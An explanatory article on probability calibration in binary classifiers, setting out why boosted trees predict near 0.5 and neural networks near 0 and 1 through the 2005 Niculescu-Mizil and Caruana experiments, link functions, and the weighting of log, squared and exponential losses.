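# Why neural networks predict near 0 and 1 and boosted trees near 0.5: loss functions, predicted confidence and calibration

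## Scores, probabilities and what it means for a prediction to be calibrated

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email, or loan applicants who will default and those who will repay. Many classifiers also report a probability for each case. Two classifiers can rank loan applicants in the same order from safest to riskiest and still report very different probabilities. For example, one might give an applicant a 0.55 probability of default, and the other 0.98. These differences follow a pattern. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, compared ten ways of training a classifier and found that boosted decision trees produced probabilities concentrated around the middle, away from 0 and 1, while neural networks produced probabilities close to 0 and 1 wherever the classes were well separated.

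For some purposes the order is enough. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) says that lenders and their regulators care most about how well a model ranks customers, because the ranking decides a customer's rating class and the rating class drives the interest rate. The size of the probability matters when someone multiplies it by a sum of money or compares it with a threshold. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the best threshold as the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed case. If a missed default costs a lender four times as much as turning away a good customer, the lender should refuse anyone whose probability of default exceeds 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If another applicant gets 0.45 from the first model and 0.02 from the second, the lender refuses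 this person under the first model and lends under the second, even though both models rank the person the same.

A credit model described in *CredWise* (2026) shows how much ranking and calibration can differ. Its developers built it with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, and measured the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for repayment). The raw predictions scored 0.2157. Giving every borrower the average default rate would have scored about 0.1327, so the raw probabilities were worse than using no model. A correction that kept the borrowers in the same order lowered the score to 0.1273, only slightly better than the constant guess. Nearly all of the excess error in the raw predictions therefore came from the size of the probabilities rather than the ranking.

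### From score to probability

Most classifiers first compute a *score*, a raw number that need not lie between 0 and 1, and then turn it into a probability. Often the score stands for a *log-odds*. To get from a probability p to its log-odds, first form the odds, p/(1 − p), so that a probability of 0.8 becomes odds of four to one. Then take the natural logarithm:

log-odds = log(p/(1 − p))

The result, also known as the logit, is zero when p is 0.5, positive above that and negative below, and it runs over all the real numbers. This is what makes it convenient. As lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison point out, any sloping straight line eventually leaves the interval from 0 to 1, so a line is a bad model of a probability, but it can be a perfectly good model of a log-odds. Solving the equation for p gives the way back, the *sigmoid* function, with F for the log-odds:

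p = 1/(1 + exp(−F))

At F = 0 the exponential is 1 and p is 1/2. At F = 2 the exponential is 0.135, so p = 1/1.135, or 0.88. At F = 4 it is 0.018 and p is 0.98, which agrees with the table in Google's *Logistic regression*. The first two units of log-odds add 0.38 to the probability, and the next two add only 0.10. The curve keeps flattening as F increases and never reaches 1.

The two loan models are easier to compare on the log-odds scale. A probability of 0.55 is a log-odds of 0.20, and 0.98 is a log-odds of 3.89, about 19.4 times as large. If the second model's log-odds are always 19.4 times the first's, 0.50 stays at 0.50, 0.52 becomes 0.83, and 0.45 becomes 0.02. The ranking stays the same because multiplying by a positive number preserves order. Any other strictly increasing function would also preserve it, so the ranking alone puts almost no limits on the probabilities.

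A *link* connects probabilities to scores. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) defines it as an invertible map from the interval between 0 and 1 to some range of values, and its inverse converts a score into a probability. One such link is the logit, whose inverse is the sigmoid. It suits log loss, a common measure of error in training, according to scikit-learn's guide *Probability calibration*. Other rules are possible. Some classifiers produce an average that already lies between 0 and 1, which their users report directly as a probability. The same scores can therefore yield different probabilities, depending on the rule used to convert them.

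### Trees, boosting and networks

A *decision tree* sorts cases using a series of questions, such as whether the applicant's income exceeds some amount or whether they missed a payment last year. Each answer leads to another question or to an end point, called a leaf. The tree's probability for a class is the fraction of training cases in that leaf that belong to the class, as scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* explains. If 30 of the 40 training borrowers in a leaf defaulted, a new applicant who reaches that leaf gets a default probability of 0.75. A leaf where every training borrower defaulted gives a probability of 1, even if it has only three borrowers. A tree with a single question is called a *stump*.

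*Boosting* builds a classifier as a weighted sum of simple ones, usually small trees, each fitted to what the earlier ones got wrong. In AdaBoost, an early and influential form, each tree casts a weighted vote for or against the positive class. Suppose three trees have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and last vote "default". Together they hold 0.7 of the weight, and this *vote share* is one natural candidate for a probability. The weighted sum of the votes is a score, and one could equally well treat it as a log-odds and pass it through a sigmoid to get a probability.

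A *neural network* consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. In a network for two classes, the last unit's total is a score, which a sigmoid turns into a probability. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana describe such a network as a linear classifier on the outputs of the hidden units, with a sigmoid at the end that calibrates its predictions. The sigmoid is therefore part of the network during training.

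The *training loss* measures how badly the model's outputs fit the known outcomes in the training data, and training adjusts the model to reduce it.

### Calibrated, sharp, overconfident

A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the cases that receive 0.8 should turn out positive. Silva Filho and colleagues write this condition as P(Y = + | f(X) = s) = s for every s between 0 and 1, where f(X) is the prediction for a case X and Y is its class.

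Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of ten cases that all receive a prediction of 0.7. If the classifier is right about seven of them, it is perfectly calibrated on those ten. It cannot be perfectly calibrated on a single case, because the outcome is 0 or 1 and a prediction of 0.7 misses by either 0.7 or 0.3. The loan applicant's outcome therefore cannot show that 0.55 or 0.98 was wrong.

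Many applicants can show it, however. The two models rank everyone identically, including ties, so the applicants who get 0.55 from the first are the same ones who get 0.98 from the second. That group has a single default rate, so at most one of the models can be calibrated for it. If 80% of the group default, neither model is calibrated for it.

*Sharpness* is how far the predictions spread from the base rate, the overall frequency of positives, toward 0 and 1. It depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) drew this distinction in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* for forecasts of continuous quantities such as wind speed, but it also applies here. A lender can measure a model's sharpness before any loan falls due, but can't check its calibration until it is known which borrowers defaulted.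 Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that gives every applicant the base rate is perfectly calibrated, as *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) notes, but cannot tell applicants apart. Gneiting et al. want forecasts to be as sharp as possible subject to calibration. The condition matters because anyone can make a forecast sharper by exaggerating it.

An *overconfident* classifier makes predictions that are more extreme than the observed frequencies warrant, and an *underconfident* one makes predictions that are less extreme. In *The Why and How of Classifier Calibration*, Flach says that an overconfident classifier separates the classes worse than its scores suggest, and an underconfident one separates them better. If 80% of the applicants in the example default, a prediction of 0.98 is overconfident and one of 0.55 is underconfident. Flach adds a mixed case, in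 which a classifier is overconfident about one class and underconfident about the other, so its probabilities are all too high or all too low.

### Reading a histogram beside a reliability diagram

A histogram of the predictions shows sharpness by counting how many fall between 0 and 0.1, between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. A *reliability diagram* shows calibration. For each of the same intervals, or bins, it plots the fraction of cases that turned out positive against the average predicted probability. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, apart from random variation.

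The idea is older than machine learning. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. It rained on 8 of the 15 occasions (53%) when the forecast was between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts were a little low. It rained 100% of the time in the two highest bins, but each holds only one forecast. This is a good reason to keep the histogram next to the diagram, so that readers can see which points are based on very few forecasts.

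A small credit portfolio in *The Gini–Bayes Connection* (Burakov, 2026) shows how the two plots work together. Of its 115 borrowers, grouped into five rating bands, 20 defaulted. Burakov supposes a model that ranks the bands correctly but squeezes their predicted risks together, by multiplying each band's log-odds by 0.6 and subtracting 0.4.

| Band | Borrowers | Defaults | Observed default rate | Predicted probability |
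|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| B | 36 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| C | 25 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| D | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| E | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

On a reliability diagram, the first four bands fall below the diagonal because their predictions are too high, and band E falls above it. The model's formula leaves a risk of 0.27 unchanged and pulls every other risk toward that value. In the histogram, 105 of the 115 predictions are below 0.3 and none are above 0.41. The model is underconfident, but a measure of ranking would not show this. Such measures compare pairs of borrowers, one who defaulted and one who repaid. Of the 1,900 pairs here, the model puts 1,192 in the right order and 357 in the wrong order, and in the other 351 both borrowers are in the same band. A perfectly calibrated model with the same bands would produce the same counts.

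When the predictions cover more of the scale, underconfidence produces an S-shaped curve. Suppose that 10% of the cases given 0.3 turn out positive, as do 50% of those given 0.5 and 90% of those given 0.7. The curve through these points starts low, climbs steeply through the middle and levels off near the top. Silva Filho and colleagues prefer to read the diagram horizontally rather than vertically, because one can change predictions but not outcomes. Read this way, the low points are too far to the right and the high points too far to the left, so the predictions are too close to the centre. Overconfidence produces the reverse, a curve that is steep at both ends and flat in the middle.

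A point below the diagonal means that the predicted probability is too high. At 0.9 this is overconfidence, but at 0.3 the same gap is underconfidence, because the prediction should have been nearer to 0.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana attribute the S-shaped diagrams of boosted trees to the shift of predictions toward the centre that the histograms show. However, a histogram alone cannot show whether a model is calibrated. A classifier that gives 0.5 to every toss of a fair coin has the most centred histogram possible and is perfectly calibrated. A histogram piled up at 0 and 1 may mean that the model is overconfident or that the problem is easy.

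### Loss, link or data

The training loss, the link from score to probability and the data could each help explain why boosted trees predict near 0.5 and neural networks near 0 and 1. AdaBoost minimises exponential loss and networks usually minimise log loss, and one of these might favour extreme predictions more than the other. The link might matter because a vote share reaches 0.98 only when trees holding 98% of the weight agree, while a network with a sigmoid output reaches it with a score of about 3.9. The data might matter because probabilities near 0 and 1 are correct where the classes barely overlap. Where they do overlap, a flexible model can still predict such probabilities if it fits its training cases too closely.

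Comparing AdaBoost with a neural network cannot show whether the loss or the link function explains the difference in their predicted probabilities, because the two models differ in both. Separating the two effects requires experiments that change only one of them, such as converting the scores of the same trained trees to probabilities with a different link function, or training the same network on a different loss while keeping its sigmoid.

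## The 2005 experiments that found the two patterns

Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana of Cornell University reported both patterns in a pair of papers published in 2005. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* compared ten methods on the same problems. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, whose online copy is dated 2012, tracked the predictions of boosted trees as the number of trees grew. The work on boosting began with a puzzling result from an earlier evaluation, in which boosted trees were excellent at classifying and ranking cases but did poorly on squared error and log loss, two measures that depend on the size of each probability.

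Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had presented an early version in January 2005 at the annual meeting of the American Meteorological Society. It covered seven methods and seven problems, with 2,000 models on each problem. Neural networks were already well calibrated in this version, and boosted trees were good at ranking but badly calibrated.

### Ten methods on eight problems

The ten methods in the full comparison include single decision trees, boosted trees, boosted stumps and neural networks. *Logistic regression* treats the log-odds as a weighted sum of the attributes, the recorded facts about each case. *Naive Bayes* also adds up evidence attribute by attribute, assuming that the attributes are independent within each class. A *support vector machine* finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, and its score grows with a case's distance from that boundary. *Memory-based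 learning* predicts from the most similar training cases. *Bagging* grows many trees, each on a different random resample of the training data, and averages their predictions. A *random forest* does the same but considers only a random few of the attributes at each split, so its trees differ more from one another.

| Problem | Positive class | Attributes | Positives | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
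| ADULT | High income, from census records | 14 | 25% | 35,222 |
| COV_TYPE | The most common type of forest cover | 54 | 36% | 25,000 |
| LETTER.P1 | The letter O, against the other 25 | 16 | 3% | 14,000 |
| LETTER.P2 | Letters A to M, against N to Z | 16 | 53% | 14,000 |
| MEDIS | Medical data | 63 | 11% | 8,199 |
| MG | Medical data | 124 | 17% | 12,807 |
| SLAC | Particle physics data | 59 | 50% | 25,000 |
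| HS | One soybean class in an airborne image | 200 | 24% | 4,366 |

For each problem, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained every model on the same random sample of 4,000 cases and used another 1,000 to fit corrections to the predicted probabilities. They drew the histograms and reliability diagrams from the large test sets in the table, with ten bins of equal width in each diagram. If the predictions on HS, the smallest test set, were spread evenly, each bin would hold about 437 cases, and its observed frequency would have a standard error of at most 0.024. But some bins are crowded and others nearly empty, so the points are less certain where predictions are rare.

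The authors also trained many versions of each method, including ten styles of decision tree, networks of many sizes and support vector machines with many kernels (functions that measure how similar two cases are). For each problem and method, the plots show the version with the best calibration before or after correction. The network plots therefore show what a well-chosen network can do, and an arbitrary network might do worse. A boosted model, however, could be selected for its corrected probabilities even if its raw ones were poor.

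### What counted as a prediction

AdaBoost does not produce a probability on its own, so the authors had to choose one. They used the vote share. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the votes of the individual trees (1 for the positive class, 0 for the negative) and α₁, α₂ and so on are the trees' weights, the raw prediction for a case x after T rounds of boosting is

f(x) = (α₁h₁(x) + … + α_T h_T(x)) / (α₁ + … + α_T)

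This number lies between 0 and 1, but AdaBoost's training does not make it match a frequency. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana call it the raw, uncalibrated prediction.

Support vector machine scores have no fixed limits, so they rescaled them by subtracting the lowest score and dividing by the range, (x − min)/(max − min). If the scores run from −3 to 5, a case on the boundary between the classes, with a score of 0, gets 3/8, or 0.375. If the data also include one unusual case with a score of 13, the boundary case drops to 3/16, or 0.19, and the case with a score of 5 drops from 1 to 0.5. The raw results for support vector machines therefore depend heavily on an arbitrary conversion, in which a single outlier can change the other cases' "probabilities". They say in a footnote that this is a bad way to scale the scores and that they used it only as a baseline.

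The networks needed no such choice, because their sigmoid output is already a probability.

### Boosted trees: toward the middle as the rounds go on

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana plotted the predictions for COV_TYPE after 1, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 1,024 rounds of boosting, each of which added one tree. With more rounds, the predictions moved away from 0 and 1 and collected on either side of the point where the classification changes, and the reliability diagrams became S-shaped.

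Some of this movement follows from the formula for the vote share. With a single tree, every prediction is 0 or 1. If a second tree disagrees with the first about a case, the prediction for that case falls between 0 and 1, and after 1,024 rounds it can equal 1 only if all 1,024 trees vote for the positive class. The formula does not explain why so many trees disagree or why the votes are so close to even.

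After 1,024 rounds, the diagrams for boosted trees were S-shaped on all eight problems, and on seven of them the predictions did not approach 0 or 1. The exception was LETTER.P1, where only 3% of the cases are positive. Some predictions there came close to 0, but the number of cases dropped sharply just before it. A well-calibrated model that could recognise the letter O would have put most of its predictions near 0, since 97% of the cases are other letters.

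In the ten-method comparison, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana report the S-shape on seven of the eight problems, and this time the exception is ADULT. Boosting overfits on ADULT, so the model chosen as best had stopped after four rounds, before its predictions had moved far. With more rounds, they report, ADULT shows the same shape as the others.

Boosted stumps made the most centred predictions. The harm is clearest on LETTER.P1 when measured by log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The raw vote shares of the best boosted stumps had a log loss of 0.28. Predicting the base rate of 3% for every case would have given about 0.19 if the paper used base-2 logarithms, as its other figures suggest, and less with natural logarithms. The stumps' probabilities were therefore worse than a constant, as in the credit model from *CredWise*. The vote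 shares of full boosted trees had a log loss of 0.10 on the same problem, which was better than the constant.

### Neural networks: toward the ends where the classes are distinct

The networks' reliability diagrams stayed close to the diagonal. Only on COV_TYPE did a correction seem to help, and then only a little.

Their histograms varied a good deal between problems. Most predictions lay near 0 or 1 on the two LETTER problems and on HS, but not on SLAC. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana attribute the difference to how well the available attributes separate the classes in each problem. They say few cases are in doubt in LETTER and HS, while the classes in SLAC overlap so much that most cases are uncertain.

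The points' closeness to the diagonal is good evidence for this explanation. If the networks' predictions on LETTER had been too extreme, the cases with predictions near 1 would have turned out negative too often, and the points would have fallen below the diagonal. The boosted trees also support the explanation, because after correction their probabilities had histograms much like those of the uncorrected networks. Two very different methods produced similar distributions, which suggests that the distributions reflect the data.

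The log losses of the corrected boosted trees are also consistent with the networks' histograms. SLAC and LETTER.P2 have nearly the same base rate, 50% and 53%, so a model that always predicted the base rate would have a log loss of about 1 on both, in base-2 logarithms. The best corrected trees got down to 0.14 on LETTER.P2 but only to 0.78 on SLAC. The gap is large, though some of it could come from the trees' own limitations with only 4,000 training cases.

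Fitting a sigmoid correction to the networks' outputs moved their predictions away from 0 and 1 and, on average, made the probabilities slightly worse. The authors attributed this to the sigmoid's difficulty in fitting the ends of the scale. If the networks had been badly overconfident, moving their predictions toward the middle should have helped, so this small result counts against the idea that networks are overconfident by nature.

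Neither paper states which loss the networks minimised. Log loss and squared error were both common for networks with a sigmoid output, and both are lowest on average when the prediction equals the true probability. Good calibration would be unsurprising with either loss, so these networks are not evidence of an effect specific to log loss.

### Naive Bayes: too far toward 0 and 1

Naive Bayes was the one method of the ten that consistently pushed its predictions too far toward 0 and 1. It does this because it assumes that attributes are independent within each class. Suppose that half of all emails are spam and that the word "prize" is four times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. An email with that word has odds of four to one of being spam, a probability of 0.80. If "winner" appears in exactly the same emails as "prize", it adds no information, but naive Bayes multiplies the odds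 by four again, which gives sixteen to one, or a probability of 0.94. With five such words, the odds reach 1,024 to one and the probability 0.999, while the true probability is still 0.80.

Real attributes rarely duplicate one another so exactly, but they often overlap, which leads naive Bayes to count some evidence more than once. In the experiments, this made naive Bayes overconfident, and its reliability curve had the reverse of the boosted trees' shape. Naive Bayes and neural networks can both produce many values near 0 and 1, so they can be distinguished only by their reliability diagrams.

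### Random forests: averaging near a boundary

Random forests were well calibrated on some problems but poorly calibrated on LETTER.P2, and their reliability diagrams also departed from the diagonal on LETTER.P1, HS, COV_TYPE and MEDIS. On these five problems, their predictions shifted toward the middle and their diagrams had a milder version of the boosted trees' S-shape.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trace this to averaging. Suppose a case has a true probability of 0, and 90 trees in a forest of 100 correctly predict 0, while the other 10 predict 0.3 because of accidents in their training data. The average is 0.03. No tree can predict less than 0 to offset the errors, so they can only raise the average. When the true probability is 1, errors can only lower it. When the true probability is 0.5, errors can go both ways and tend to cancel out. Averaging noisy probabilities therefore pulls predictions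 away from 0 and 1, and the pull grows with the noise.

Bagged trees are averages too, but they were well calibrated on most problems, with small gains from correction on MEDIS and LETTER.P2. Unlike bagging, a random forest makes only some of the attributes available at each split, so its individual trees vary more. The authors also conclude that if an average over many trees is well calibrated, then single trees must be well calibrated on average over different samples of training data. Any one tree may still be far off, because it depends so much on the cases it was grown from.

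Despite the drift in the forests' probabilities, random forests, bagged trees and neural networks had the lowest squared error and log loss of the ten methods before any correction, averaged over the eight problems.

### How far the results reach

Once boosting had run long enough, the boosted trees' predictions shifted toward 0.5 on every problem, and this shift was an error. The networks predicted near 0 and 1 on problems where the classes were distinct, but not on SLAC, and these extreme predictions were mostly warranted.

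That verdict applies to carefully selected networks trained on 4,000 cases with at most a few hundred attributes, and it may not extend to data with many more attributes. In 2008, Caruana, Karampatziakis and Yessenalina tested methods on such data, using squared error among other measures, and found that the methods' relative performance changed as the number of attributes grew. More recently, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) ran a similar test on binary problems with 21 classifiers, including current boosting programs and neural networks built for tables of data.

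The experiments are much weaker evidence about the training loss. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana note that boosted trees, boosted stumps and support vector machines are all *maximum margin* methods, which are designed to put training cases well on the correct side of the boundary, and they regard the S-shape as characteristic of such methods. But random forests are not designed to do this and still showed a milder S-shape on five problems, so centred predictions do not require exponential loss.

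Sorting the methods by link fits the results more neatly. Boosted trees, boosted stumps, support vector machines and random forests all output an average or a rescaled score, and their predictions tended toward the middle. Logistic regression and neural networks used a sigmoid and were well calibrated. Bagged trees are an exception, because they output a plain average but were also well calibrated. The methods also differ in much more than their link.

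The authors came closest to isolating the effect of the loss when they reran boosting with log loss instead of exponential loss. With full trees, the predictions then moved too close to 0 and 1 to be well calibrated. But these predictions differed from the vote shares in both link function and loss, so the shift cannot be attributed to the change in loss alone.

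## What log loss, squared error and exponential loss each reward

We can calculate the effect of the loss, which the 2005 experiments could not isolate. For a fixed true probability, we can find the prediction with the lowest average loss and check whether it is closer to 0.5, or closer to 0 or 1, than the true probability is.

### One case, three losses

In this section, p is the true probability that a case is positive, q is the predicted probability and F is the score. All logarithms are natural.

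| Loss | If the case is positive | If the case is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (1 − q)² | q² |
| Log loss | −log q | −log(1 − q) |
| Exponential loss | exp(−F) | exp(F) |

Squared error and log loss take a probability q, while exponential loss takes a score F. With labels y of −1 and +1, exponential loss is exp(−yF). Log loss can also take a score. If q is the sigmoid of F, log loss becomes log(1 + exp(−yF)). Silva Filho and colleagues note that log loss is often used to train neural networks, under the name cross-entropy.

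A case is positive with probability p and negative with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is p times the first entry plus 1 − p times the second. For squared error this is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²

The slope of this curve in q is 2(q − p), which is negative below p and positive above it, so the curve is lowest at q = p.

The expected log loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its slope, (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), also changes sign only at q = p. The expected loss is lowest there, where the score is F = log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the true probability.

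For exponential loss the expected value is p exp(−F) + (1 − p) exp(F). Its slope is zero when p exp(−F) = (1 − p) exp(F), or exp(2F) = p/(1 − p), which gives

F = ½ log(p/(1 − p))

*Additive Logistic Regression* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2000) recast boosting as fitting log-odds. Its Lemma 1 shows that the score F minimizing expected exponential loss is half the log-odds. Solving for the probability p gives p = 1/(1 + exp(−2F)), the ordinary sigmoid with the score doubled.

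A loss is *proper* if its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability q equals the true probability p, and *strictly proper* if no other prediction does as well. Squared error and log loss are both strictly proper. In *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) wrote exponential loss as a function of q by replacing the score F with half the log-odds of q. The loss becomes √((1 − q)/q) for a positive case and √(q/(1 − q)) for a negative one. They call this boosting loss, and it is also strictly proper. If the score is converted to a probability with the matching link, the expected value of each of the three losses is lowest at q = p, so none of them favours 0.5 or the extremes.

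### Eighty positives in a hundred

Suppose a model must give the same prediction to 100 cases, 80 of them positive. A decision tree does this for the cases in each leaf, and Friedman and colleagues note that their lemma also applies there, with the observed proportion in place of p.

For 80 positive and 20 negative cases that all receive the same prediction, squared error is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.8. Log loss is lowest at a score of log 4, or 1.386, and exponential loss at half that, 0.693. Under their respective losses, both scores correspond to a probability of 0.8. At a score of 0.693, each positive case has an exponential loss of 0.5 and each negative case a loss of 2, so the two groups contribute 40 each. Increasing the score to 1.386 would raise the total exponential loss from 80 to 100, the same as at a score of zero.

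Anyone who puts 0.693 through the ordinary sigmoid gets 0.667 instead. The model has learned the right proportion, and the conversion has moved it toward the middle. The same happens at every level except 0.5:

| True probability | Best score under exponential loss | Read with the matching link | Read with the ordinary sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.203 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
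| 0.80 | 0.693 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 1.099 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 2.298 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Doubling a score that came from log loss is the opposite mistake, and it makes predictions too extreme. A score of 1.386 becomes 2.773, which raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.94. Neither mistake changes the ranking of the predictions.

The centred histograms of 2005 came from the vote share, not this factor of two. But the example shows that a wrong link alone can make a model underconfident, even when it has learned the probabilities perfectly.

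The factor of two is also easy to get wrong, because it depends on how the loss is written. Friedman and colleagues write log loss as log(1 + exp(−2yF)), which makes its best score half the log-odds, the same as for exponential loss. A score of 0.693 then corresponds to a probability of 0.8 under both losses. Converting a score to a probability therefore requires knowing the exact formula that training minimised.

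*Composite Binary Losses* gives a general rule for finding the link. Take any smooth loss φ that depends only on yF, and let φ′ be its slope. If the loss can recover probabilities at all, the conversion must be

q = φ′(−F)/(φ′(−F) + φ′(F))

The correct formula for converting a score F into a probability depends on the loss. For log loss it is the sigmoid of F. For exponential loss it is exp(F)/(exp(F) + exp(−F)), which is the sigmoid of 2F. Any other conversion gives wrong probabilities even when the scores are the best possible.

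### Losses that do move predictions

Some losses do pull the best prediction away from p. Buja and colleagues consider the absolute difference between outcome and prediction, raised to some power r. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero shows that the best prediction has odds of

q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(r − 1)), for r above 1

Of these powers, only r = 2, which is squared error, gives a proper loss, and its best prediction has the correct odds. With r = 3, the best prediction for the group with 80 positives is 0.667, the same as with the wrong link, because both halve the log-odds. With r = 1.5, the best prediction for that group is 0.94. With r = 1, which is absolute error, the best prediction is 1 when p is above 0.5 and 0 when p is below 0.5.

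*A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) describes the general case, in which a classifier trained with an improper loss converges to some distorted version of the true probability, and more data does not remove the distortion.

Support vector machines usually minimise *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − yF). Its expected value is lowest at a score of 1 for every p between 0.5 and 1, and at −1 for every p between 0 and 0.5. Cases with true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95 therefore have the same best score, and *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (Mey and Loog, 2019) shows that no link can recover the two probabilities from it. The 2005 experiments rescaled support vector scores crudely, but hinge loss has no correct link that they could have used instead. The usual remedy is to fit a sigmoid to the scores after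 training.

### The price of a confident mistake

The three losses penalize wrong predictions very differently. The table shows each loss for a negative case at several predicted probabilities, using the matching link function for exponential loss.

| Predicted probability | Squared error | Log loss | Exponential loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.6 | 9.9 |
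| 0.999 | 1.00 | 6.9 | 31.6 |

Multiplying a loss by a positive constant doesn't change which predictions minimize it, so a fair comparison divides each loss by its value at a prediction of 0.5. For a negative case predicted at 0.99, the loss is 3.9 times its value at 0.5 under squared error, 6.6 times under log loss and 9.9 times under exponential loss. Squared error never exceeds 1, while the other two grow without limit as the prediction for a negative case approaches 1.

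Exponential loss does not make a model timid, so it does not explain why boosted trees stay near 0.5. It falls faster than log loss or squared error as a correct, confident prediction moves closer to 0 or 1. Take 100 cases of which 99 are positive, all predicted at 0.9. Moving the prediction to 0.99 lowers the total exponential loss of the positives by about 23 and raises the loss of the one negative by about 7, so the total falls. Moving it on to 0.999 lowers the loss of the positives by only about 7 more and raises the loss of the negative by about 22. The total is lowest at 0.99, which is the actual share of positives.

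### Where each loss puts its weight

The losses agree about the best prediction, but they put different prices on missing it. The slopes found above have a common form. Each is the error, q − p, multiplied by a positive function of q, which Buja and colleagues call the *weight function*:

- Squared error: a constant
- Log loss: 1/(q(1 − q))
- Exponential loss, with its matching link: 1/(q(1 − q)) raised to the power 3/2

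These hold up to constant factors, which depend on how each paper scales the losses. For a small error, the extra expected loss is about half the weight times the square of the error.

Squared error weights errors equally at every probability. Log loss gives 25 times as much weight at 0.99 as at 0.5, and exponential loss gives 127 times as much. Suppose a model predicts 0.51 where the true probability is 0.50, and 0.99 where it is 0.98. Each error is 0.01 and adds 0.0001 to the expected squared error. The first adds 0.0002 to expected log loss and the second adds 0.0039, about 20 times as much. For exponential loss, the first adds 0.0002 and the second adds 0.0175, 87 times as much.

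Exponential loss therefore puts the most emphasis on accuracy near 0 and 1. A loss that put little emphasis on the extremes would concentrate its weight near 0.5, but it would not necessarily pull predictions there. For example, the *spherical score*, another strictly proper rule, has a bell-shaped weight function that peaks at 0.5, and the best prediction under it is still p.

The weights also give the importance of each decision threshold. A lender who refuses anyone with a default probability above 0.2 needs the model to put each applicant on the correct side of 0.2, and has little use for the difference between 0.6 and 0.7. Buja and colleagues show that every proper loss is a weighted sum of the costs of wrong decisions at all possible thresholds. Squared error weights all thresholds equally. Log loss and exponential loss give more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, where one kind of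 mistake costs far more than the other.

*Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger, 2015) gives the example of a storm forecast that both fishermen and restaurant owners use. A fisherman who could lose a boat might stay ashore at a forecast of 0.25, while a restaurant owner might not send staff home until it reaches 0.75. A forecaster who chooses a loss function implicitly chooses whose decisions matter more.

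Buja and colleagues doubt that exponential loss has much to do with boosting's good results, because its weights are so lopsided. They argue that boosting most likely succeeds despite its loss, because it builds very flexible models, for which the choice of loss matters less.

Integrating a weight function gives the *canonical link*. For log loss this is the logit, as *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks* (2026) shows, so the canonical and matching links are the same. For boosting loss the canonical link is (2q − 1)/√(q(1 − q)), not half the log-odds. A canonical link guarantees that the loss is convex in the score, so its curve has no higher local minima where training could get stuck. Exponential loss is convex in the score even without a canonical link. Squared error combined with a sigmoid is not convex, so training may have more trouble reaching the minimum,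 even though it is in the right place.

### When the model cannot represent the truth

Everything so far assumes that the model can give each case its true probability. Mey and Loog prove that minimising a suitable loss recovers the true probabilities if and only if some model in the family produces them. If none does, minimising the loss gives the closest model in the family, and each loss measures closeness differently.

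Suppose a lender's model predicts default from an applicant's number of warning signs. Its log-odds must be proportional to that number, so they are b for applicants with one sign and 2b for those with two, and only b can vary. The two groups are the same size. In the first case below, 70% of the one-sign group and 99% of the two-sign group default. In the second, 90% of each group default. In neither case does any value of b fit both groups.

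| | Case 1, one sign | Case 1, two signs | Case 2, one sign | Case 2, two signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Squared error | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Log loss | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Exponential loss | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

In case 1, exponential loss gives the most extreme predictions of the three, because minimizing it trades accuracy at 0.70 for a closer fit at 0.99. In case 2, it gives the least extreme predictions, because it heavily penalizes predicting 0.98 when the true probability is 0.90. When a model fits poorly, the choice of loss can therefore affect how extreme its predictions are, but the direction depends on the data. Poor fit gives no general reason for one loss to produce centred predictions and another extreme ones.

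Elliott and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by analysis and simulation. The choice of proper loss makes no difference in large samples if the model is correct. When the model is wrong, different losses can lead to different forecasts and decisions, except under symmetry conditions that real data are unlikely to satisfy.

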